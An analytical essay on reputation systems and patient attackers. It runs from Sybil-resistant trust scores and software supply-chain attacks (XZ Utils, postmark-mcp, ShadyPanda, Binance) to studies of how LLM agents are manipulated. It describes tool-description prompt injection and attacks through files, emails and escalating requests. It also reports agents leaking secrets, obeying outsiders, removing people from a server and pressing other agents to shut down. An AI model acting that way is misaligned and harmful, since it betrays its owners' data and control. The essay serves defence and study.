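If anyone can return under a new name, a system that treats newcomers well also treats returning cheats well. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this with a game in which random pairs of players meet each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Some players leave after each round, and new ones replace them.

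Players with permanent names can keep cooperating by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round, but if players can change names freely, a cheat avoids the punishment by coming back as a newcomer. One remedy is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, even though those players sometimes cheat them. A player with a good record then has a reason to keep their name, because a new name would mean going through this treatment again.

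This is unfair to genuine newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, everyone could threaten to stop cooperating after a single act of cheating, but one slip of the finger would then ruin the whole system. If a share α of the players leaves after each round, the best achievable average payoff is about

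1 − α / (2 − α)

When a tenth of the players leave each round, this comes to 0.95, so the distrust leaves players with about 5% less than they would gain from full cooperation.

The dues in this game can be small because they only have to cancel the gain from cheating, which is one point. To cancel the gain from a $5,000 false invoice, the email agent would have to demand dues worth thousands of dollars. Its current dues of 98 polite emails are worth far less. Friedman and Resnick also find that starting newcomers on low stakes, as the agent does, is less efficient than dues that benefit the established members. On eBay, new sellers pay dues of that kind by accepting lower prices.

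### How EigenTrust combines many opinions

Fake members can praise each other, so a network that pools its members' opinions needs a rule for whose opinions count. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), give more weight to the opinions of trusted members. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where any computer, or peer, may offer fake files.

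Each peer first gives every other peer a local score, the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that its scores add up to 1. This normalisation prevents a malicious peer from giving its allies arbitrarily high scores. It also erases the difference between a stranger and a peer with a bad record, since both get zero.

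The network then calculates global scores by averaging the opinions repeatedly, weighting each by the current global score of the peer that holds it. In each round,

new score of j = (1 − a) × (sum over all peers i of i's opinion of j × i's score) + a × p

Here p is j's share of a fixed allowance for pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, and a is the weight of that allowance. For all other peers, p is 0.

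In an example with three peers, A, B and C, only A is pre-trusted, all the trust starts with A, and the parameter *a* is 0.2. A has had nine good downloads and one bad one from B, and three good and one bad from C. A's local scores are therefore 8 for B and 2 for C, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2. B has had good files from A but mostly bad ones from C, so its normalised scores are 1 for A and 0 for C. C, the attacker, gives A and B 0.5 each.

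| | A | B | C | Fake peer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| After one round | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 | – |
| After two rounds | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 | – |
| Final scores | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.09 | – |
| Final scores if C adds D | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

In the last row, C has created a fake peer, D, and each gives all its trust to the other. C's score doubles even though the other peers' ratings of it haven't changed. Without the allowance for pre-trusted peers, a fifth of A's trust would flow to C in every round and never come back, so C and D would end up with all the trust. With the allowance, C and its fake peers together can't hold more than about a third of the trust, however many fake peers C adds.

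Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted. When 40% of all peers were malicious and vouched for each other in a chain, about 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose sources at random, compared with about 10% if they used EigenTrust. The remaining fakes were mostly due to good peers sharing bad files by mistake. Malicious peers did better when they also supplied some genuine files, because this earned them trust from good peers.

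The protection depends on keeping every pre-trusted peer out of the attacker's group. The calculation is also vulnerable, because peers compute each other's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a group with more than 40% of the network could influence the results. They thought a group that large was unlikely without a Sybil attack, and suggested preventing such attacks with a puzzle that computers couldn't solve, like reading text in an image, though software can now do that easily.

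### Which scores can resist fake identities?

The doubling of C's score is an instance of a more general problem. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between members, so that swapping their names would change nothing. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, prove for networks with fixed links that no symmetric score is Sybil-proof. The intuition is that an attacker can build a copy of the entire network out of fake accounts. One of those accounts then has the same position as the most trusted honest member and must get the same score. (Giving everyone an identical score would avoid this, but such a score is useless.)

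An asymmetric score starts from particular members, such as the person asking. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which asymmetric scores based on paths or flows are Sybil-proof. Roughly, a chain of vouchers must not get stronger as it gets longer, and an attacker must not gain by splitting one account into several. Trust is then like water flowing from the owner through pipes of limited width, where an attacker who adds pipes behind the last honest one gets no more water.

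EigenTrust is asymmetric because of its pre-trusted peers, but identity C still gained trust by creating identity D. Trust circulated between the two and was counted again on each pass. A trusted starting point is therefore necessary but not sufficient to prevent an attacker from gaining trust by adding identities.

### Fake ratings and fake downloads in 2026

Some markets for AI agents have no trusted starting point, and each new identity costs little or nothing. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, has been in use since January 2026. It lets anyone except an agent's owner or operator rate the agent, but an owner can get around that rule by opening another blockchain account.

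In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May. They flagged reviewers as likely Sybils if their accounts were first funded by the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
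| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Unrelated people could get their first deposit from the same exchange, so a common source of money doesn't prove a common owner. But Xiong and colleagues also found groups of reviewers who moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. The ratings flagged as fake weren't all praise. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, they raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

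For the median agent on each blockchain, a single top rating was enough to lift the average rating above 90 out of 100. The standard also sets almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

According to the standard, unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and other services are expected to filter them. The sums at stake are still small. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments that Xiong and colleagues could attribute to it, though that was 259 times the cost of a rating. The study doesn't establish that the fake ratings caused anyone to lose money.

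Download counts are a cruder sign of trust, and attackers fake them too. Programmers and AI coding agents install ready-made packages from registries such as npm, and a high count makes an unfamiliar package look safe. According to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), the security company JFrog spent six months tracking two dozen malicious npm packages with more than 370 million downloads in total, almost none of them from real users. The attackers had set up throwaway projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that repeatedly reinstalled the packages, and they stole about a quarter of a million euros in cryptocurrency.

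An attacker may be able to make a package look popular without fake users. Tenable's *Download pumping* (2026) describes a package called ambar-src, whose creators uploaded 428 harmless versions in two hours. Automated mirrors and security scanners downloaded each new version, and the package had more than 30,000 downloads by the time the malicious version appeared three days later. When Tenable published test packages, each version got about 136 downloads. Adding an installation script that changed with each version raised the figure to 158, probably because such scripts attract more scanning. Malware scanners were therefore making suspicious packages look more popular.

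Tenable recommends waiting three or four days before installing any new version, because researchers usually detect malicious ones within a couple of days. The wait has to restart with each version. If it ran only from the package's first upload, the three days of harmless uploads would have used up most of it.

### Remedies and the people they shut out

The simplest remedy is to charge for each identity. A $10 fee would add only $1,000 to the cost of 100 accounts, so a fee has to be large to stop a determined attacker. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players can exclude poor ones. A genuine customer with a single question would be unlikely to pay $500 to ask it. Paying by card would also tie an otherwise anonymous sender to a real name.

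A deposit is fairer than a fee because honest senders get it back. If the agent never paid a sender more than that sender's deposit without review, an attacker with 100 accounts would need 100 deposits and would gain nothing from the extra accounts. But small suppliers may not be able to tie up the money, and somebody has to decide when a sender forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick prefer plain fees because many people online distrust a central judge. Senders can post a deposit without revealing their names, although a dispute over the deposit might reveal them.

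The company could instead accept invoices only from verified organisations. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of 90 papers either recommended such certification or offered no solution. Certification deters casual attackers because each extra identity requires a company registration and perhaps a bank account, but an attacker can still set up shell companies. It also excludes many sole traders and informal businesses, and requires owners to disclose who they are.

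Proof of personhood limits each person to one identity without necessarily revealing who they are. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person and where each gets one online persona. Friedman and Resnick proposed a cryptographic method, which they explain with an envelope and carbon paper. An applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside. A trusted intermediary checks that the applicant hasn't had a pseudonym before and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, so the applicant can prove that the pseudonym is valid even though the intermediary has never seen it.

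The intermediary could still guess who is behind a pseudonym by noticing who applied just before it appeared, so users have to wait before using a new one. The scheme also excludes people who can't attend in person or prove their identity, and it makes it hard for users to start over after their reputation is ruined. Friedman and Resnick stress that some people, such as members of a support group for AIDS patients, need anonymity, so their scheme gives each user a separate pseudonym for each community.

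Allowing each person only one identity also limits organised crime only loosely. The romance-scam operation in Myanmar had about 300 staff, so it could have had about 300 identities. And many businesses will have good reasons to run several AI agents under one person's name.

The remaining option is to let trust flow only from the owner's own contacts. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this to payments between AI agents. Each agent sets a limit, or capacity, on how much it trusts each of its contacts. A payment can go through only if one or more chains of contacts from the payer to the recipient have enough capacity. The system reserves that capacity until the payer reports back. Good or neutral feedback frees it for later payments, and bad feedback destroys it.

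Honest agents can lose at most the total capacity of their links to the attacker's accounts. For example, if they have two such links with a capacity of 10 each, they can lose at most 20, even if the attacker adds more accounts and gives the links between them a capacity of 1,000 each. The agents' exposure also stayed within its limit in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

In a simpler version for the email agent, the owner might let each of ten long-standing partners introduce new senders, and all the senders a partner introduced would share a $500 limit. If a careless partner introduced 100 fake suppliers, the company could lose $500, instead of the $50,000 it could lose if each supplier had its own $500 limit.

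This puts newcomers who know nobody at a disadvantage. AgentValve lets new providers buy their first link from a trusted starting agent, which brings back the entry fee. It also keeps its network of trust on a public blockchain, where competitors could see who trusts whom. Attackers can also use up other people's capacity by buying through honest agents and then complaining, but they must pay honest sellers to do so. If chains have at most five links, each dollar the attackers pay can destroy at most four dollars of capacity between honest agents.

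AgentValve's limit on losses depends on how much trust honest agents extend, whether the attacker has one account or thousands. A single patient attacker can raise that limit by serving honest agents well and persuading them to extend more trust.

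## What have patient attackers done in practice?

Most of the patient attackers described so far exist only in simulations and worked examples. The best-documented real ones have attacked through software. People tend to approve a program once and then accept whatever updates its makers send, so an attacker may find a maker's good reputation worth waiting a long time for.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

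XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. On Linux systems such as Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, the program that handles remote logins loaded part of XZ Utils, so anyone who tampered with XZ Utils might get into a very large number of computers. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming his trusted helper. These are the main dates, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024):

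| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin accepts a change from Jia Tan for the first time |
| April to June 2022 | Two unknown people complain about slow progress and call for a new maintainer |
| By 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan can change the code directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor and releases it in version 5.6.0 |
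| 28–29 March 2024 | The programmer Andres Freund finds the backdoor and warns the public |

The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on an affected computer without logging in.

Jia Tan earned Collin's trust with real work. Many of the patches look fine in hindsight, and in June 2022 Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". The email agent's owner might count only useful contacts toward a sender's trust score. That would make a patient attack take more work, but this attacker was willing to program for two years.

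The two people who complained were probably fakes, which would make this a very small Sybil attack. Their email addresses don't appear anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. One of them complained in April 2022 that a patch from Jia Tan was being ignored, although Collin had already accepted four others. When Collin mentioned his long-term mental health problems, the second one expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the project. (In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in one of its security tests had used fake identities to press a software maintainer, who refused, to approve malicious code.)

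Jia Tan needed about 14 months to gain direct access to the code, and then waited almost 14 more before adding the backdoor. The attacker spent the wait preparing, although in theory a sender who could steal and doesn't is more likely to be honest. The preparation consisted of steps that could each have been innocent on their own. Jia Tan redirected bug reports from Google's automated testing service, merged a change that the backdoor later relied on, switched off a related test and took control of the project's web page.

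Freund, who works at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. According to TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack*, he noticed that remote logins on a Debian test system were using a lot of processing power and that a debugging tool was reporting errors. He said finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences".

The attacker, Jia Tan, almost waited too long. On 29 February 2024, five days after the malicious release, another programmer proposed a change to Linux that would have stopped the login program from loading XZ Utils. The change would apparently have defeated the attack, and the developers accepted it on 5 March. Jia Tan then pressed the makers of Linux systems to adopt the malicious version before the change reached them.

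The break-even formula for patient attacks left out this risk, which has the same effect as impatience. If the prize has a chance h of disappearing before each contact, the attacker should multiply the discount factor δ by 1 − h. For example, if there is a 1% chance each working day that the company will stop paying invoices automatically, even a perfectly patient attacker should discount the prize as if δ were 0.99. An owner who occasionally changes the rules therefore makes waiting less attractive, though still profitable.

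The attacker did little damage compared with what was possible. Freund found the backdoor about five weeks after its release, when it had reached the development and testing versions of Debian and a beta version of Fedora. Debian went back to older code and rebuilt the computers it uses to prepare its software, in case the backdoor had spread to them. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records no break-ins.

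### An email tool for AI assistants

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI assistants to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. In September 2025 someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the package registry. It let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, so it is the kind of tool the company's email agent might use.

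The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every outgoing email. Koi's software flagged the change in behaviour. The developer didn't reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. Copies that were already installed kept forwarding email.

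The postmark-mcp package was published on 15 September and a malicious version followed two days later, according to Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package*. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates a public report to 25 September. These dates don't fit Koi's account of long-standing trust, in which a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before it becomes malicious.

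The harmless period therefore lasted two days, even though it included 15 releases. Under the basic formula, 15 clean releases give a score of 0.94, enough for the email agent to share documents. If a score counts releases, an attacker can raise it in an afternoon, as the 428 harmless versions of ambar-src also showed.

Users probably trusted the package largely because of its name. Postmark says the package was an impersonation and that it had not published its own MCP server on npm. The attacker copied the code from Postmark's official project and added one line. Checking who published the package would have been a better defence than waiting to see how it behaved.

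The number of victims is uncertain. Koi assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and guessed that 300 organisations were using it and that it was copying between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of a little over 1,643 downloads before removal. Many of these may have been automated. At the rate Tenable measured for its test packages, a package with 16 versions would get almost 2,200 downloads without any real users. The number of victims could therefore be far below 300, although even one company's password resets and invoices could be worth stealing.

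### Browser extensions that changed after six years

The maker of a browser extension can update it without asking the user each time. In December 2025, Koi described a group it calls ShadyPanda, which used such updates to turn ordinary extensions into spyware.

Five of the extensions are the clearest example of a long harmless period. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that they had operated normally since 2018, until an update in mid-2024 made them download and run new code every hour. They recorded the websites people visited and sent this history to the attackers. About 300,000 people had one of the five installed. The harmless period may have been shorter for some of the extensions, because Information Age reports that only the first of the five dates from 2018.

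Clean Master, one of the five extensions, also won official approval through its good record. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google had featured and verified it. That approval applied to the version Google had reviewed, but the 2024 update let the attackers replace the extension's behaviour every hour. The stores have since removed all five extensions. Koi published its report almost a year and a half after the update.

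Most headlines give a figure of 4.3 million infected browsers, but a separate spyware operation accounts for most of that total. According to Information Age, at least five extensions with four million users were still sending browsing data to servers in China on 1 December 2025. Only 300,000 of the infections, about 7%, clearly resulted from six years of good behaviour.

ShadyPanda also kept its first malicious activity out of its five older extensions. Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions* links the group to 145 extensions and dates that first activity to 2023. The five older extensions kept their clean records for about another year. If the browser stores had known that the same group was behind all the extensions, they could have removed the five before the malicious update.

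It's unclear whether the group planned the attack in 2018. The developers may have started an honest business and later found a more profitable use for it. Koi wonders the same about the developer of postmark-mcp, who used his real name and had a page full of legitimate projects. The XZ Utils case looks more deliberate because it involved apparently fake supporters in 2022. The difference hardly matters to users, since a developer who changes their mind has the same clean record as one who planned the attack from the start.

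### A demonstration with no waiting

An attacker doesn't need years of good behaviour if a single approval also covers any later change to a tool. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 in a research experiment with no real victims.

The researchers gave an AI agent access to two MCP servers. One was a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The researchers played the attacker and controlled the other, which first offered a harmless tool. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced it with a malicious one that interfered with how the agent used WhatsApp. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* explains that the attack could steal a user's entire message history and send it out through WhatsApp.

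The attack works because a tool's maker writes the description that an agent reads to learn what the tool does. The new description is a prompt injection. The malicious tool didn't need permission to read messages, because the agent already had it and followed the instructions in the description. A separate trust score for each tool wouldn't have helped much, because the WhatsApp server behaved as it should.

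An agent could ask for approval again whenever a description changes, but honest developers change descriptions too, so users would soon tire of the requests.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They had spent five months getting into employees' computers, according to the company's account, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

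In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's cryptocurrency wallets clicked on a malicious search ad and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed and rightly replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did at work.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine job-hunting site. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the supposed recruiters gained his trust. An interviewer shared a social media account with personal photos and videos, and the engineer had a video call with the head of the fictitious company. Near the end of an interview, the recruiters asked him to download a coding assignment containing malware onto his work computer.

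On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. One was the engineer from June, whose new computer held a credential for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used that credential to run a malicious script. In the first four minutes they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets.

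Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and began to block withdrawals, but the theft continued for nearly four hours, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). By 3 November about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. Binance has promised to repay its customers. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

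The attackers spent five months preparing, but they did not have to behave well for all of that time. The second engineer heard from the recruiters and ran their file in the same month, so the attackers needed his trust for a few weeks at most. After that they relied on inherited trust, since his computer already had access to the AI tool.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that this tool was the only new element. The attackers used a fake recruiter, a tampered download, stolen credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model", he told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). He thinks people have worried for years about attackers using their own AI and have paid too little attention to attackers using the victim's. His reading fits the published steps well. How much the tool mattered is less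 clear, because an attacker with an engineer's computer might have reached the other two in some other way. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it considered them part of the problem.

Segal also points out that employees who suspect a fake interview have a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting they were looking for another job. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. But an attacker who uses a pretext like this can expect a longer reputation lag, because the only person who could report the harm is reluctant to do so.

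The theft from Drift Protocol, another cryptocurrency exchange, is closer to the case of the false supplier who writes to the email agent. Drift lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026 and blamed a North Korean group. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes the method as exploiting human trust rather than breaking through technical defences. A supposed trading firm dealt with people who worked on Drift. The Record reports that one of them may have been compromised by copying code the firm shared, and that the firm urged another to download a possibly malicious app. Investigators found that some of the fake identities overlapped with those used in a $50 million theft in 2024, so the attackers may not have had to create every identity from scratch.

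### How long attackers had to wait

| Case | Harmless period | What the attackers gained | Time from first harmful file or update to discovery or public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Almost 28 months | The right to change and release the code | About five weeks |
| postmark-mcp | Two days | A place in other people's email systems | Eight days |
| ShadyPanda's five extensions | Up to six years | Control of updates for 300,000 users | Almost a year and a half |
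| Binance | Less than a month | An engineer's willingness to run a file | Four to eight weeks |

The length of the harmless period has no obvious connection with the damage. The most costly attack needed one of the shortest periods, and the attackers with the second longest had barely begun when Freund discovered the attack. Attackers seem to wait only as long as they have to. Collin took more than a year to share control of his project, while a job applicant expects a coding test within weeks.

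In all four cases, one decision gave the attackers lasting access. Collin didn't have to approve each of Jia Tan's releases, and the extensions' users didn't have to approve each update. If the email agent stops asking for review once a sender reaches 0.99, it gives attackers the same opportunity.

We can't tell from these cases how common such attacks are, because they include only attacks that somebody discovered and wrote about. The XZ Utils backdoor was nearly missed. Attackers who gave up while still building trust are missing from the list, as are those nobody has caught. Binance reports that it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but it's unclear how many involved attempts to build trust. Koi, which sells a product that blocks suspicious updates, discovered two of the four cases, so the selection partly reflects what one company looks for.

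The cases also don't directly test a computed trust score. Collin and the Binance engineer used their own judgment. Users of the extensions had Google's endorsement, which is closer to a score, but they still decided for themselves what to install. Collin apparently felt guilty about his slow replies, and that guilt could not have affected a formula. But a formula would have raised Jia Tan's score for every harmless patch, including the one that only added a settings file for text editors.

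The attackers' reputations played little part in how they were caught. Freund investigated slow logins, and Binance's alert concerned the size of the transfers. Koi's software did use postmark-mcp's history, but only as a baseline. It flagged the package because the sixteenth release behaved differently from the 15 clean ones before it.

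## Do language-model agents trust familiar senders without a score?

An agent may treat some senders better than others even if nobody has programmed a trust score. A language model's answer depends on everything it reads, and an agent with memory reads its notes on a sender, or the earlier correspondence, along with each new message. If the company deleted the email agent's scores, the 98 polite emails would still be in the mailbox and could still affect how the agent treats their sender.

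Researchers have studied several effects that are easy to confuse. An agent may give a sender more because of earlier contact (familiarity), because the sender seems senior (apparent rank), or because the sender asks for slightly more each time (gradual escalation). A patient adversary who sends only harmless messages before the attack would benefit from familiarity alone.

### Friendly conversation before an argument

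*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one language model could win another's trust. The experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, with the same model on both sides of each conversation. In some runs, the models made small talk for three turns each. In others, the researchers inserted a ready-made friendly conversation, or told the model in its system prompt that it already had a relationship with the other model, such as a long collaboration.

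They then measured trust in three ways. They used a questionnaire designed for couples to ask the model how far it trusted its partner. They had it play investment games to see how much of an imaginary $10, $1,000 or $100,000 it would hand over. Finally, the partner sent one message arguing against the model's usual answer to a contentious question, and the researchers checked whether the answer changed. The argument was the same with and without the trust-building.

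On 434 contentious questions, small talk raised the share of changed answers by about 16 to 18 percentage points, depending on its style. On 1,225 comparisons between politicians, the increase was 5 to 10 points. Telling the model only that its partner was another AI added about one point. Small talk had little effect on investments overall, and DeepSeek-V3 invested less after trust-building when the stakes were high.

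The models' questionnaire answers about trust were a poor guide to their behaviour. Across 24 versions of the trust-building, the correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour ranged from −0.54 to 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so an owner can't find out whom an agent trusts by asking it. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found a similar gap in assistants that handled notices forwarded by users. After the researchers added recognisable signs of a scam to the notices, the assistants still carried out the harmful request in 64.6% of those they rated 1 or 2 for credibility.

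The experiment by Buyl and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of harmless contact, since the argument never changed. But it didn't include an equally long conversation without friendliness, so perhaps any earlier chat would have had the same effect. Changing an answer about whether the moon has an atmosphere is also very different from paying an invoice. The 2026 conference version used the same three models, so the results may not apply to later ones.

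### Recognised names and files

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces with access to files, email and the web. Most tests used OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents. In each of 120 cases, the attack came through an instruction file, a web page or an email that seemed to be from a colleague. An attack counted as successful if the agent fully carried out the intended harmful action.

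| Model | Instruction file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 45% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 55% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 60% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 75% | 60% |

The agents had no score for each channel, but all five models were most vulnerable to instruction files and least vulnerable to web pages. Vulnerability also varied with the surrounding software. Email attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 45% of the time with one program, and 58% and 62.5% of the time with two others.

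A smaller test with Sonnet 4.6 looked at whether the agent recognised the sender, using eight cases with five secrets each. The agent leaked all 40 secrets when the workplace files mentioned colleagues by name, and 19 when the researchers replaced the names with job titles and left the harmful content unchanged. Recognition clearly helped the attacker, but the attacker had used a colleague's name rather than earning trust through good behaviour. The test doesn't show whether an agent would come to treat a supplier's name the same way after 98 emails.

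Familiar files had a similar advantage. Sonnet 4.6 ran a malicious script without inspecting it when the script had replaced an existing file that meeting notes already mentioned. It read an equivalent script that arrived as a new file and refused to run it. This is only one pair of cases, but the browser extensions that turned malicious after six years similarly exploited people's trust in familiar software.

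Longer conversations also made attacks more successful. In eight finance cases, increasing the conversation from ten turns to 64 raised the success rate from 50% to 77.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 75% to 95% for GPT-5.1. Wei and colleagues suggest that the agent learns the team's habits and relationships and so becomes more willing to follow trusted sources. However, the extra turns were with the agent's own user, not with the attacker. The 64-turn version also includes 16 turns that ask for documents in which secrets could leak, more than the short version's ten turns in total.

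### Rank and role

In tests with Sonnet 4.6, an email from the treasurer, who handled the payments in question, got the agent to disclose confidential data, but an email from the more senior chief financial officer did not. Emails from junior staff and automated accounts were even less effective, and the agent always refused to send data to unknown addresses. Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent judges whether the sender would plausibly make the request.

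That explanation is reasonable, but the chief financial officer's request was also vaguer, and vague requests generally did badly. Wei and colleagues don't give success rates for each role. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found a more conventional effect of rank, with agents in a lower-status role more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Those requests came from a standard set of questions, some as mild as asking for a dirty joke. Rank may matter more when nothing about the request looks out of place.

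The agents also checked what senders told them. When a trusted colleague's email contained a false payment detail, the agent compared it with five other files, all of which contradicted it, and flagged a likely fraud. It accepted the false detail only after the researchers planted it in five places. An outsider who can only send emails would find that hard, unless the agent saves incoming attachments among the company's own records.

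The checking was uneven, though. In three web-page tests, Sonnet 4.6 checked the claim when the page told it to change a record. When the page merely reported a problem, the agent passed the false information on. Its firmest protections didn't depend on the sender at all. It never forwarded credentials to an unauthorised address or destroyed files in any of the tests, while GPT-5.1 did so in 60% to 63% of the relevant cases. (One appendix also lists newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but Wei and colleagues report no success rates for them.)

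### Requests that grow step by step

A sender can also divide a harmful task into requests that look harmless one at a time. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tests this with STING, an automated attacker that invents an innocent-looking persona, plans the steps and rewords a request whenever the agent refuses. The tests covered 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each, or 176 scenarios. The score is the average percentage of the harmful task that the agent completed.

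| Model | Single request | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |

*How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the team works, reports that some agents were twice as likely to complete harmful tasks. More precisely, the score roughly doubled for three of the five models. The increase for Gemini 3 Flash was within the margin of error.

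Gradual escalation alone can't explain these increases. STING could try up to ten plans per scenario, with up to ten turns each, and the researchers counted the best result, while the single request got only one attempt. But more turns alone weren't enough, since an older multi-turn method designed for chatbots did worse than the single request with every model.

STING also provides little evidence about familiarity, because its requests served the harmful plan from the start. And the attacker played the agent's user, whose requests the agent is meant to follow. A supplier who emails the company's agent has less authority over it. Talokar and colleagues tested no models newer than those in the table, which date from late 2025.

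### Obeying people who aren't the owner

Agents don't always keep that distinction between users and outsiders. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, files and lasting memory, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper presents case studies and doesn't report failure rates or cover later models.

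The agents often complied with requests from people who had no authority over them. Both Claude agents ran most of the commands one such researcher requested, unless they looked openly harmful. Another researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got a Kimi agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. A second Kimi agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly, but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

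Gradual escalation worked on Ash too. Ash had published researchers' names without their consent, and one of the researchers rejected each apology and demanded more. Ash deleted names from its memory, showed him the changes and agreed to leave the server. But it refused to erase its entire memory file, and it went back on its promise to leave as soon as its owner told it to stay.

One attack resembled a patient attacker's. A researcher persuaded Ash to write a set of rules with him and keep a link to them in its memory. He could still edit the rules, and later added harmful instructions. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down and, when asked to enforce the rules, removed people from the server. The early cooperation got the link into Ash's memory, but the later harm depended on the researcher's ability to edit the file, much like a tool that is changed after approval.

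The agents also refused many requests. One wouldn't forge an email's sender, even after several attempts to present the request as a harmless exercise. Another resisted instructions hidden in images and encoded text, as well as more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. Jarvis had already given a researcher the owner's emails, but still refused when he asked it to alter them.

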